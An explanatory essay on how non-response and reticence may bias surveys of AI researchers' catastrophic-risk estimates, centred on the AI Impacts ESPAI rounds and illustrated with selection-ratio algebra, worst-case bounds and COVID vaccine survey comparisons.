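# Non-response and reticence bias in surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic risk

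## From a researcher's belief to a published estimate

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish research on artificial intelligence (AI) about where the technology is heading. The series, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), includes questions about human extinction. In October 2023 the median answer to one of these questions was 5%, meaning that at least half of the researchers who answered it gave a chance of 5% or more.

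People often cite that figure as what AI researchers think. It comes from the roughly 15% of invited researchers who took part, any of whom could have reported a number they did not believe. Researchers who did not answer may hold different views from those who did, and survey statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias. Researchers who answer, or who speak in public, may withhold their true estimate or report a more acceptable one, which is reticence.

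### A belief in the form of a number

A subjective probability is a degree of belief expressed as a number. A researcher who puts 5% on a catastrophe thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty. In conversation, people call this number "p(doom)", though they differ on what counts as doom and by when. ESPAI's question is more precise about the outcome but sets no deadline. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

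Grace and colleagues give AI researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past progress as a reason to survey them. They also warn that these experts in AI research have no known skill at forecasting, so nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology adds two arguments for asking them. First, commentators had often asserted that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if every number in it is a rough guess. Second, a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding.

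Nobody can check the answers. A meteorologist who forecasts a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how often it rained, but a catastrophe of this size happens at most once. If humanity is fine in 2100, someone who said 5% and someone who said 40% can both call that outcome consistent with their view, and their forecasts will still be open because the ESPAI question had no deadline. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who predict when AI will match humans across most work also have no track record, because none of their forecasts has resolved. It cites an analysis of 95 older predictions in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and just like the forecasts that had already failed.

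One workaround is to identify the people who are most accurate on questions that do resolve, and to trust their estimates of catastrophic risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, the institute collected predictions on 172 questions from 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records). The outcomes of 38 questions are now known. Participants' accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the method does not yet show whose estimates to trust.

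### The steps from belief to number

Ines, a hypothetical researcher who trains robots at a company, privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. That estimate can disappear or change at five points before it reaches a newspaper.

Ines must first be in the *sampling frame*, the list of people a survey sets out to reach. For the 2023 ESPAI, this was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). The list had about 21,800 names, and Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 92% of them. If Ines spent 2022 building a product instead of publishing, or if her employer had stopped letting her publish, she is not on the list, and sending more reminders won't bring in her answer. This leads to coverage bias when the people missing from the list think differently from the people on it.

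Ines then has to respond to the invitation. *Unit non-response* means that an invited person gives no answers at all. The organisers described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that opinions about risk would have little influence on who took part. If Ines ignores the email because she is on holiday, the survey only loses a little precision. If she deletes it because she recognises the organisers as people who worry about extinction, and she disapproves, her absence is connected to her opinion, which produces non-response bias. The connection can also be indirect. If company researchers are busier than academics and also more worried, their absence lowers the published figure even though none of them stayed away because of the subject.

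A researcher who starts a survey may still skip a particular question, which is called *item non-response*. This was rare in the 2023 survey, where on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered the version of the extinction question with the 5% median, mostly because the organisers randomly assigned participants among three versions of the question.

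Suppose Ines, a researcher, believes the risk is 10%. She might enter 5% because she imagines a colleague seeing her answer, or she might leave the question blank. A blank is recorded as item non-response, and analysts can't tell whether she was reticent or bored. Her answer may also be inaccurate when she is being honest, because she may never have put a percentage on her unease before and the question's wording may influence the number she gives. AI Impacts discusses the suspicion that people write "5%" for a chance they would, on reflection, call minuscule, and replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0 or 1. Whether or not that reply is right, better questions might fix this kind of error, but more privacy would not, because the respondent isn't concealing anything.

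Finally, people who quote the result can misreport it. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean" prediction, when the mean was more than three times that. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a much more hostile article, correctly reported that half of respondents said 5% or more. Writers also shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction", and AI Impacts concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability its participants assigned to literal extinction.

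Definitions change in the same way. ESPAI's main question about timing concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Sarma and colleagues state this definition correctly in their summary, but when they discuss the survey's results they describe HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. This much lower threshold comes from an older survey. A reader who relied on this description would think AI researchers expect much slower progress than they do.

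Ines could also share her view publicly without a survey, which introduces a different selection effect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* is about timelines, but much of its reasoning also applies to risk. People tend to volunteer beliefs they think others do not share, and people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to talk about it than people who expect it in a century. The essay very roughly estimates that this shifts median timelines by less than a decade. The effect should be weaker in surveys, where answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and where most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions.

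### Representative, sincere, accurate

Critics and defenders of the 5% figure are often arguing about different properties. A figure is *representative* if surveying the whole field would have produced about the same result. It is *sincere* if it matches what the respondents believe, and *accurate* if those beliefs are right about the world. "Only 15% answered" is a complaint about representativeness, "They are hyping their own product" is about sincerity, and "AI researchers have always been bad at predicting AI" is about accuracy. Evidence that settles one of these complaints does not help settle the other two.

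A toy field of nine researchers makes the separation visible. Their true beliefs, in per cent, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40, and Ines is the one at 10. The median belief is 5%. Various things can now happen to it:

| What happens | Numbers the surveyor receives | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers sincerely | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 | 5% |
| The two most sceptical refuse | 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 | 10% |
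| The same two refuse, and Ines writes 5 | 2, 3, 5, 5, 15, 20, 40 | 5% |

In the last row, the published figure equals the field's true median of 5% only because two errors cancel. If the surveyor guaranteed anonymity and Ines wrote her sincere answer of 10, every answer would be sincere, but the published median would double to 10%. A correction for non-response would change how many people each answer represents but leave Ines's 5 unchanged. The table doesn't show whether 5% is a sensible estimate of the danger.

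Survey forecasts can be inaccurate even if everyone responds and answers candidly. In the 2023 ESPAI, the organisers asked a random group of participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If the two questions describe nearly the same event, as Grace and colleagues think they may, the two dates cannot both be good forecasts, and neither turnout nor candour explains the gap.

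Forecasts that have resolved also give reason to doubt experts' accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, subject experts gave an AI system only an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Selection into the field is another reason for doubt. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, so even a perfectly representative survey of the field would overrepresent that view.

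Which properties matter depends on how the estimate will be used. To refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried, a survey needs a reasonably representative sample and sincere answers, but the forecasts don't have to be accurate. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on prevention does need accurate forecasts. It would do better with a dozen unrepresentative people known to be good at this kind of forecast, if anyone could identify them.

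Self-selection can certainly bias a sample. A self-selected audience at Harvard, surveyed for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from ESPAI. It is harder to tell which way a survey of researchers is biased.

### Why the direction of bias is open

People usually suspect that researchers who worry about AI risk are more likely to respond, which would raise the published estimate. AI Impacts agrees that this probably happens. Researchers who work on preventing AI catastrophes tend to know about the survey and like it, and a handful have written in to check that their colleagues were invited. But AI Impacts argues that there are too few of these researchers to move the median much.

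But worried people also have reasons to keep quiet, which would push the figure down. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said publicly that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the statement as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Someone in Ines's position who saw this reaction could reasonably conclude that people would be suspicious of her if she gave her own 10%, however they interpreted it. She might then report a lower number even on an anonymous form, out of habit or because she doubts the anonymity.

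Sceptics can also distort the figure if they boycott a survey because they dislike how others will use the results. Their absence raises the median, as in the toy field. There is little direct evidence of such boycotts. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why. Twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. The worries included advocacy for slowing AI down and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Someone with the second worry may be quite alarmed about AI, though not about extinction.

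Other sceptics may talk freely if dismissing extinction risk doesn't hurt them at work, and public debate will then overrepresent their opinion. The same researcher may skip the survey and write newspaper columns against "doomers", and so be missing from the 5% but prominent in the press. If survey answers turn out more pessimistic than public statements, reticence could explain the gap, but so could a difference between who answers surveys and who speaks publicly.

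## How missing answers bias an average

A few lines of algebra show how the size of non-response bias depends on how strongly researchers' silence is connected to their opinions. They also show how much selective answering it would take to overturn a particular claim about the 2023 ESPAI, which is much more for some claims than for others.

### Response probability and opinion

Everyone on the list has some chance of answering. Ines, the hypothetical researcher at a company, might answer one survey email in ten, while a friend at a university answers one in five. Write $\pi_i$ for person $i$'s probability of answering and $y_i$ for that person's opinion, expressed as a number. The friend's opinion is twice as likely as Ines's to reach the surveyor, so on average it counts for twice as much. With a long list, the respondents' mean comes out close to

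$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i y_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}.$$

The *covariance* of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The mean of $\pi_i y_i$ is therefore $\bar{\pi}\,\bar{y} + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi, y)$, where the bars denote means over the whole list. Dividing by $\bar{\pi}$ gives

$$\text{respondents' mean} \approx \bar{y} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, y)}{\bar{\pi}}.$$

The last term is the non-response bias. It is zero if opinion and willingness to answer are unrelated, and positive if people with higher estimates are more willing to answer.

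This formula describes means, and the 5% that people quote is a median. But the formula also applies to shares, because a share is the mean of ones and zeros. If every researcher who gives a catastrophe at least a 5% chance (the "concerned") scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the mean score is the share who are concerned. The median is at least 5% whenever that share is more than half, and it falls below 5% if the share falls below half.

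Suppose a list has 1,000 researchers and exactly 500 are concerned. If 20% of the concerned researchers answer and 10% of the others do, the surveyor receives 100 answers from one group and 50 from the other. The response rate is 15%, and the published share is 67%. The covariance here is 0.025, and dividing it by 0.15 gives the error of 17 percentage points. Other combinations give quite different results:

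| Concerned researchers who answer | Others who answer | Overall response rate | Published share (true share 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 67% |

A survey with a 15% response rate can still be unbiased, but a low response rate increases the bias from any difference between people who answer and people who don't. If the two groups' averages differ by 10 points, the survey's average is off by 8.5 points at a 15% response rate and by 2.5 points at 75%. At a 75% response rate, the groups would have to differ by 34 points to produce the same 8.5-point bias.

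The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude that there is no simple relationship between a survey's response rate and its bias, so surveyors cannot rely on fixing bias by getting more people to respond. Part of their evidence is a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 specialised studies of non-response, in which the survey methodologists Groves and Peytcheva found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and its bias. Reminders can even increase bias. If they doubled the response rate of concerned researchers in the example above to 40% and left that of the others at 10%, the overall response rate would rise to 25%, but the published share of concerned researchers would become less accurate, at 80%.

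### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a very cautious way to handle missing answers. It assumes nothing about the people who didn't answer and reports the whole range of results their answers could have produced.

In the 2023 survey, about 15% of the people invited took part, and about 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. (This question was broader than the extinction question with 1,321 answers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives its median as 5% and its mean as 9%, from 2,704 answers.) Participants who gave at least 5% therefore make up 0.15 × 0.58, or 8.7%, of those invited. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if nobody who stayed away would have given at least 5%, to about 94% (8.7% plus the missing 85%), if all of them would have. The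 median could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Judged by worst-case bounds, almost every survey looks worthless. Some medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, but even at 60% the bounds would run from 35% to 75%, too wide to establish a majority. The worst case is also peculiar, because the true share could be 9% only if all of the roughly 15,700 invited researchers who didn't answer put the risk below 5%.

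Still, the lower bound is useful. More than 1,500 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the views of non-respondents can't lower that count. If those answers were sincere, they refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

### The selection ratio

The bounds are this wide because they allow any difference in how readily the two groups answer. The *selection ratio*, $r$, is the response rate of concerned researchers divided by that of other researchers. In the table above, response rates of 20% and 10% give a ratio of 2, as do rates of 100% and 50%, so both rows end at 67%.

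Let $p$ be the true share of concerned researchers and $q$ the share among respondents. Selective answering multiplies the odds by $r$:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = r\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q}{q + r(1-q)}.$$

The response rate no longer appears in the formula and only limits how extreme $r$ can be. If 15% respond and 58% of them are concerned, $r$ cannot exceed about 14.5, where the formula gives the worst-case 9%.

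Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, worked through an example of this kind during the debate over the 2023 results. He assumed that 40% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. (Grace and colleagues report between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question.) If those researchers were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it would be 31%. If everyone else were instead 1.5 times as likely to respond as they were, it would be 50%, and the field's median estimate would be about 10%.

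The same arithmetic applies to the 58% who gave at least 5%:

| Selection ratio | True share giving at least 10%, if 40% of respondents do | True share giving at least 5%, if 58% of respondents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 (no selection) | 40% | 58% |
| 1.37 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% |

The headline median is easily changed by differences in response rates. Setting $p$ to one half in the formula gives $r = q/(1-q) = 0.578/0.422 \approx 1.37$, using the share before rounding. At an overall response rate of 15%, this means that 17.3% of concerned researchers answered and 12.7% of the others did. If the gap were any larger in that direction, the median for the whole list would be below 5%.

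The weaker claim that many AI researchers see a real risk is much harder to overturn. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would still make up almost a third of the list. For their share to fall below one in ten, they would have to be more than twelve times as likely to respond.

The ratio need not be the same in both columns. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not may have a much stronger motive to answer than someone who puts the chance at 5%, or a stronger motive to avoid the subject. Selection among people with such high estimates would barely affect the median, but it could shift the mean a lot.

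### Are large ratios plausible?

Christiano thought a ratio of 3 was implausibly large and said even 2 would surprise him. The invitation and most of the questions were about AI progress, and participants rarely skipped any questions, so he saw no obvious way for views on extinction to have a huge effect on whether someone took part. The biggest demographic differences in response, such as between academia and industry or junior and senior authors, were ratios of about 1.5, and he guessed that the effect of opinion was around that size. It could go either way, so 40% might really be 30% or 50%. He was judging from general experience and said he hadn't seen research that would help measure the effect.

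He also appealed to the "piranha problem" from statistics. Dozens of traits could plausibly influence whether someone answers an email, such as workload, nationality, career stage, curiosity and need for a gift card. They can't all have large independent effects, because there isn't enough variation in the decision for them all to explain. If something as indirectly related as an opinion about extinction doubled the response rate, many other traits should too.

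A critic in the same discussion was unconvinced, arguing that nobody can rule out serious bias when 85% of the answers are missing, and that this subject is more loaded than most. The critic thought respondents were probably younger and lower paid than non-respondents, and more likely to be academics and to know the earlier surveys and their reputation. One of two computer science professors the critic had talked to also said the results did not match the level of concern among colleagues. Christiano accepted that some people might have remembered press coverage of the earlier risk results, but did not think it was clear which way this would bias the new ones.

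The two professors are poor evidence against the survey, because a person's colleagues are also a selected sample, and a much smaller one. The demographic differences are better evidence, but they have less effect on opinion than the critic implied. Suppose half the list are academics, who respond at 18%, and half are company researchers, who respond at 12%, a ratio of 1.5. If 50% of the academics and 60% of the company researchers are concerned, the true share is 55%, and the survey would find 54%. The large difference in response rates moves the result by only one point because the two groups have similar opinions. To reach a selection ratio of 2 or 3, either many such differences must bias the result in the same direction or people must be responding because of their opinions.

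Christiano has a decent case that a substantial minority of the field is concerned. But he has not shown that the 5% median holds, because it falls at a ratio of 1.37, which is within the range he considered plausible.

### The data defect correlation

Christiano's argument relied partly on a sense of how big correlations usually are, and the bias formula can be rewritten in those terms. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each person's probability of answering with the plain fact of whether they answered, scored 1 or 0. The error in the respondents' mean is then exactly

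$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the response rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion across the whole list, a measure of how much people disagree. $\rho$ is the correlation between whether someone answered and their opinion, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*. The result follows from algebra alone and needs no assumption about why people answered.

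At a 15% response rate the square root is 2.38. For a share near one half, $\sigma$ is 0.5. A data defect correlation of 0.05 therefore shifts the share by 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5, which is about 6 percentage points. Meng cites another statistician who called a correlation of this size "extremely modest".

Meng also works out how large a perfectly random sample, with everyone answering, would be equally accurate. This *effective sample size* is at most

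$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

which comes to about 70 when $f$ is 0.15 and $\rho$ is 0.05. The 2023 survey's 2,704 answers would then be worth no more than 70 answers from researchers chosen by lottery. The usual margin of error for 2,704 answers is about 2 percentage points either way. For 70 it is 12.

Sending out more invitations would not help. If ten times as many researchers received the survey and decided whether to answer in the same way, there would be about 27,000 answers with a margin of error of 0.6 points, but they would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 70. Meng calls this the "big data paradox" because more data makes people more confident in an answer that is no closer to the truth. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains that this seems paradoxical only because conventional error bars cover chance and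 leave out bias. Grace and colleagues had about four times as many participants in 2023 as in 2022, mainly because they recruited from six publication venues instead of two. This roughly halves the random error but does not change the bias unless researchers at the new venues decide differently about whether to answer.

Converting selection ratios into correlations gives Christiano some support. In his example, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a data defect correlation of about 0.08, and a ratio of 3 to about 0.24. The larger figure would be a surprisingly strong link between answering an email about AI progress and holding a particular view about extinction. But a correlation of only 0.066 would be enough to lower the 58% to 50%.

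Selection ratios are safer to compare across surveys than correlations, because even marked selectivity produces a tiny correlation when very few people respond. Using a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Applying that number to AI researchers would wrongly suggest negligible bias, because Meng's calculation was for a sample of 1% of eligible voters. In his illustration, about 0.95% of Trump supporters and 1.05% of other voters report their plans, a selection ratio of 0.9. This makes an even race look like 47.5% to 52.5%. The same ratio among AI researchers would produce the same error of 2.5 points, but at a 15% response rate the correlation would be about −0.02.

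Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the answers alone, because the data include only people who answered. Meng also assumes that the recorded answers are honest, so any reticence adds a separate error.

### Vaccine surveys

Measuring the bias directly requires the true answer from another source. Surveys of catastrophic risk have no such source, but surveys of COVID-19 vaccination do, because health authorities counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys, two of them very large, with the official count for the first months of 2021. By late May, a survey run through Facebook put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, when the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021).

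The last column below applies the selection-ratio formula to these results. If selection accounted for the whole error, vaccinated people would have to be that many times as likely as unvaccinated people to end up in the survey.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in May 2021 | Implied selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 2.1 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 1.8 |
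| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4 points | 1.2 |

The Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10 for estimating the vaccination rate in April, yet its stated margins of error were too small to see on a chart. The Axios–Ipsos margins were much wider and contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. That survey's panel came from a random sample of postal addresses, and the company gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. A small sample did not by itself make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

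So a ratio of 2 can arise without an obvious mechanism. Being vaccinated presumably wasn't what led most people to answer a Facebook survey, but people without a college degree were less likely both to be vaccinated and to be in the Facebook sample. The same may have been true of rural residents and supporters of one political party. Several modest differences can add up if they all point the same way, which weakens Christiano's piranha argument. The big surveys were still wrong after their organisers weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and gender.

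The vaccine surveys are only loosely comparable to surveys of AI researchers. Their implied ratios include errors from false answers and from missing people who were never on Facebook, as well as from non-response. US adults are also far more varied than people who published at the same six venues in the same year, so the researchers have fewer large social divisions that could affect who responds. The vaccine surveys show that a well-funded, competently run survey can have a ratio of 2, but they are weak evidence that ESPAI does.

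Surveys that ask the same question in the same country can go from giving figures that are too low to giving figures that are too high within a year. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys with official vaccination records. Among 34 surveys of adults under 60, the median error was 9.8 percentage points. Seven of the eight surveys from the first half of 2021 gave figures that were too low, while 23 of the 26 later ones gave figures that were too high.

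Christiano's fallback position was that non-response does less harm to comparisons, such as how the field's views change over time or which risks it takes most seriously. If the bias is the same in two years, subtracting one result from the other removes it. The vaccine evidence on this is mixed. Bradley and colleagues found that both of the large US surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. That can happen even if people's willingness to respond never changes. With a constant selection ratio of 2, a true vaccination rate of 5% looks like 10% and a true 53% looks like 69%, so the apparent rise is 59 points instead of 48.

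Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that biased surveys measured differences better than levels. In India, a Facebook survey with about 25,000 answers a week overestimated the vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average, and its typical effective sample size was 2. Effective sample sizes were larger when the researchers used Facebook survey data to estimate changes over time in India and the US, and the difference between women and men in the US, but they were still far smaller than the number of answers.

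Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four venues explained the change and found no notable effect on opinion. But ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI appeared between the surveys, and they may have changed which researchers wanted to answer as well as what researchers thought. If people who expected fast progress became keener to take part, some of the thirteen-year shift came from a change in who responded.

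## Who answers the largest survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run several checks on who takes part in ESPAI. The checks give good reason to think that the 5% median is not the result of AI safety enthusiasts taking part, but they can't measure how many sceptics chose not to.

### Four rounds

The first round, in 2016, went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports answers from 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. Participants were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst.

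AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a rerun that put almost identical questions to authors from the same two conferences. The organisers wrote to a random half of them because a different survey was using the other half of the addresses. Halving a list at random reduces precision somewhat but does not bias the result. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach from six venues and offered each $50 or an equivalent donation to charity.

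| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely good" | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Want more priority for safety research | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 20% | 5% | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 10% | 5% | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 70% | 2047 |

The median of 5% in every row seems more stable than the opinions it summarizes. In 2023, 58% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore answered from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of those presumably typed exactly 5. The median falls among these identical answers, so it would still be 5% if the share giving at least 5% dropped from 58% to 51%. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from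 14% to 9%, while the median did not change. This matters because several of AI Impacts' checks consist of showing that some subgroup also has a median of 5%.

The median answers to the three versions of the 2023 extinction question were 5% for the general wording, 10% for the version about humans failing to control advanced AI, and 5% for the version limited to the next hundred years. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its higher median is a sign that these numbers are rough.

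Much less information is available for the 2024 round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the respondents' view of the technology as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before. The summary gives no response rate, but turnout seems to have fallen a lot. AI Impacts' methodology FAQ says the 2024 invitations went to tens of thousands of people. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 8% of them answered, roughly half the 2023 rate. Lower turnout doesn't necessarily mean more bias, but it makes more extreme selection ratios possible.

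### Where the 2023 invitations went

Grace and colleagues' count for 2023 makes it possible to see where people disappeared:

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Names on publications | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Reached the end | 2,650 |

The response rate was 15%, or 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses. Of the 15,681 who did not answer, 15,189 (97%) never opened the survey, so they had not seen its questions. If their opinions kept them away, they must have been reacting to the emails or to something they already knew about the survey.

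Many non-respondents probably missed the emails. Most recipients got an announcement on 10 October, an invitation on the 15th and four reminders between the 17th and the 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th. A researcher who was travelling or had a strict spam filter could easily have missed all six.

The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering may have done so because they disliked something they saw. If all of them put the risk below 5%, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall below 5%.

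But for the 492 alone to account for the result, more than nine in ten of them would have to hold estimates below 5%, compared with 42% of the people who did answer. That is very unlikely. AI Impacts points out that visitors could see only the first three pages before they had to answer a question, and that only the third page mentioned extinction. Some of the 492 will have closed the survey before reaching that page, and others perhaps meant to come back later.

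In 2023, 95% of participants who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned about extinction, and the next least concerned 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers after accounting for drop-out, and at the 45th after accounting for both groups. Both percentiles are still 5% because so many respondents gave that answer. AI Impacts therefore seems right that drop-out did not produce the 2023 median.

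AI Impacts also draws a bolder conclusion from the low drop-out rate. It argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers who object most strongly are the least likely to have started, and those who did start had a $50 reward as a reason to finish. The survey could therefore have had a 95% completion rate even if objectors had stayed away.

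The argument that few participants dropped out doesn't apply to 2022, when only 536 of 738 (73%) finished. The question about long-run outcomes got 559 answers, so 179 people who had answered other questions gave no usable answer to it. Of the 559, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If all of the other 179 would have given it a lower chance, the true share among participants was 36%, close to the 38% recorded in 2023. Part of the apparent fall in concern between the two years might therefore come from unworried people dropping out in 2022. It might equally be a real change of opinion, and we can't tell which from the totals for the two years.

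### The claim that only 4% answered

Some critics of the 2022 round have claimed that only 4% of researchers answered the extinction question. That figure can be reconstructed from the survey's response numbers. A 17% response rate and 738 respondents imply about 4,300 invitations, and the question about failing to control AI got 162 answers, just under 4% of that total. A reader comparing the 162 answers with the 738 participants could easily assume that more than three quarters of the participants saw the question and declined to answer it.

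Most participants who did not answer the question about failing to control AI never saw it. To cover more ground without making the survey longer, the organisers showed most questions to a random fraction of participants. One group got the question about failing to control AI, which 162 people answered, and another got the general extinction question, which 149 people answered. According to Grace and colleagues, more than 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, so at most 180 people saw the question about control and at most 18 of them skipped it.

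Skipping a question can bias the results because the choice to skip may be connected to opinion. If a hundred unworried people skip it, the remaining answers are too pessimistic. When a computer instead picks a hundred people at random and never shows them the question, the others are still a fair sample of participants, and the only effect is more random error. With 162 answers, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 8 percentage points either way. When the organisers repeated the question in 2023, they got 661 answers, and the median was 10% in both years.

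The same method of counting gives an absurdly low figure for 2023. The question about the next hundred years got 655 answers, equal to 3.5% of the working addresses, but 95% of that year's participants answered some version of the extinction question. Every participant also received the separate question about long-run outcomes, and 97% answered it.

The criticism is still valid as a point about ordinary unit non-response. About 83% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2022 did not take part, and a quarter of those who did gave no usable answer about long-run outcomes. Both losses could bias the result. The 4% figure combines them with a third, harmless loss, which makes the total look far worse.

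### What the emails gave away

AI Impacts' main precaution against researchers' opinions affecting who responded was a vague invitation that did not mention risk. Researchers who knew nothing else about the survey could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction.

Some recipients did know more. The invitation named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds. AI Impacts plays down both clues, noting that the 2016 abstract is entirely about timelines and that extinction comes up only some way into the page on the 2022 results. It also reports that only four people mentioned the lead organiser, Katja Grace, by name in their written comments in 2024. But people who write comments have already decided to take part, so this count doesn't show how many recognised her name and deleted the email. The FAQ also opens by mentioning that the 2016 survey was the 16th most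 discussed paper in the world in 2017, which somewhat weakens the argument that few AI researchers would recognise it.

In 2022, Grace sent small batches of invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts itself and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the danger from advanced AI. Some invitations had no logo. The combinations of logos all got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation were changing at the same time.

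Even a careful version would have measured the wrong thing, because the response rate can stay the same while the mix of respondents changes. Suppose a blank letterhead brings in 50 concerned researchers and 50 unconcerned ones, and the Institute's logo attracts 15 more concerned researchers and puts off 15 unconcerned ones. Both batches produce 100 replies, but the share of concerned researchers rises from 50% to 65%. To detect this, the organisers would have to compare the *answers* under each letterhead, with far more than a handful of people in each batch.

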